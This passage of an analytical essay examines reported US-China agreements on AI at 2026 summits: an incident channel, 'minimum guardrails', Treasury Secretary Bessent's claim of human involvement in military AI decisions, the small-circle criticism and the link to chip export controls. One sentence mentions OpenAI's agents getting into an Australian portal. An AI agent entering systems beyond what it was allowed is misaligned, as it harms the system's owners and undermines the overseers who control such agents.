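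The Chinese account, from Xinhua, is the most cautious. Its one sentence on AI reports Xi's call for coordination and human control but no reply from Trump, and it does not mention guardrails or weapons. Shortly after the meeting, NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted that Washington had not yet published its own account.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he told reporters at the White House that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us", KJZZ reported.

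Bessent made the most specific claim, also on 20 November, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks includes it.

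| Reported agreement | Where the claim comes from | Does the Chinese written account include it? |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue and an incident channel, September | Written statements by both governments | Yes |
| Coordination on AI risks and human control, November | Xi's remarks in the Chinese account | Yes, as a proposal by Xi |
| "Minimum" or "joint" guardrails, November | Trump's remarks to the press | No |
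| Human involvement in military decisions, November | Bessent's television interview | No |

If Bessent is right, his claim is the most important one in the table. China did not join the US-led declaration on military AI in 2023, and a government that signs only what suits it would likely be reluctant to restrict its own armed forces. The new agreement would also go well beyond the one China reached with Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes.

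However, Bessent first described the agreement as covering "any" military decision and then "major" military actions. A drone that chose its own target would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored.

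Even a clear rule requiring human involvement could fail in practice, because an officer could technically comply while approving every machine recommendation within seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI so it can decide faster than its opponents. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

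The military agreement probably reflects a shared sentiment, but I would not yet treat it as a commitment by China. Treasury Secretary Bessent's summary of a private conversation is weak evidence of what the Chinese government has accepted. Beijing has neither confirmed nor denied his account, and Xi's general call for human control is compatible with it.

### Whether two countries make a small circle

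The September agreement was awkwardly timed for Beijing. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) dates Xi's visit to Washington from Wednesday to Friday. That Wednesday at the Security Council, China's UN ambassador condemned exclusive small circles.

A critic could argue that two powers setting the terms of AI safety are the smallest possible group. About 190 other countries have no part in the talks, and they did not choose China or the United States to represent them. Trump's phrase "the two of us" supports this criticism, as does Wang Yi's remark in October that the two "first-tier" AI countries should work out globally applicable rules together.

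Beijing can support the incident channel and oppose the San Francisco Declaration without contradicting itself, because the two differ in the harm they do to outsiders. The channel binds only the Chinese and US governments, which promise to warn each other of incidents. It does not deny anyone chips, models or market access, so a country such as Kenya loses no options when the channel opens.

Outsiders could still miss out on information. When OpenAI's agents got into the Australian portal, the victim was in neither of the countries setting up the channel. If a similar accident affected Australia and China, Washington might warn Beijing within hours and Canberra much later, or not at all. The September texts do not require the two governments to warn other countries, though they do not prevent it.

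The reply is weaker for shared testing methods and guardrails. Bessent said before Shenzhen that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The exchange would at first affect only American and Chinese developers. But those developers make most of the leading models. If the two governments agreed on common tests, other countries would in effect be using products built to rules they had no part in writing, which is the same complaint Beijing makes about Western governments.

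China could avoid the contradiction by taking any common tests to the UN and letting other countries change them, as its own account of its conduct suggests it would. It has had little chance to do so because no tests have been agreed yet. Vladimir Putin, who joined Xi and Trump in Shenzhen, said that all three leaders broadly agreed on the need to watch for security threats from AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. But adding a third power such as Russia would not help much, because the talks would still leave out almost every other country.

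### Whether China tied the talks to chips

The Shenzhen meeting also tested the advantage account, which predicts that China will stall on safety when Washington tightens export controls. Three days before the meeting, Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027.

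China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the new rules violated the two leaders' understandings, but Xi still met Trump and asked for coordination on AI risks. The following week, China extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that American manufacturers need. The available accounts don't mention any Chinese demand for chips in return for cooperation on AI safety.

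This counts somewhat against the advantage account, but concern about AI is not the only other explanation. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told NDTV that "Trump is Xi's best option" for stopping further controls, because the pressure for them comes from other parts of the administration. Xi also has a party leadership congress next year and presumably wants quiet relations with Washington until then. He therefore had good reasons to continue all talks with Trump, including those on AI. Beijing would give stronger evidence of concern about AI if it suspended other talks during a dispute but kept the incident channel open.

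### Xi's call and Trump's refusal

VOA reported that Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed care. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's call for human control, and many readers probably concluded that China, unlike the United States, was ready for limits.

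Xi's and Trump's positions differ, but the contrast is easy to exaggerate. In the sentence that Xinhua published, Xi asked for coordination between the two governments and did not propose global regulation, although his diplomats do want a larger role for the UN. Trump rejected global rules but said he wanted guardrails with Xi. Before the September summit, Trump claimed that China shared his wish to leave AI policy "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi was more measured on that visit, speaking of a responsibility to manage AI for good and keep it under human control.

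Xi's call shows that he is willing to discuss AI risks with China's main rival, and to say so publicly at a summit he was hosting. It doesn't show that he would accept limits on Chinese models or let foreigners check them, since a government can endorse human control without restricting any company. The call was also safe to make, because Xi had good reason to expect that Trump would refuse global rules. Xi could have given the same speech whether he wanted strict limits or only the credit for proposing them.

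Trump's refusal is similarly poor evidence of what he would accept in private. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in America's lead allows him to approve talks with China, but that an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Xi and Trump are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Xi could show more than goodwill there by confirming Bessent's military agreement in writing, or by proposing a definition of "incident" that would require China to report accidents at its own companies.
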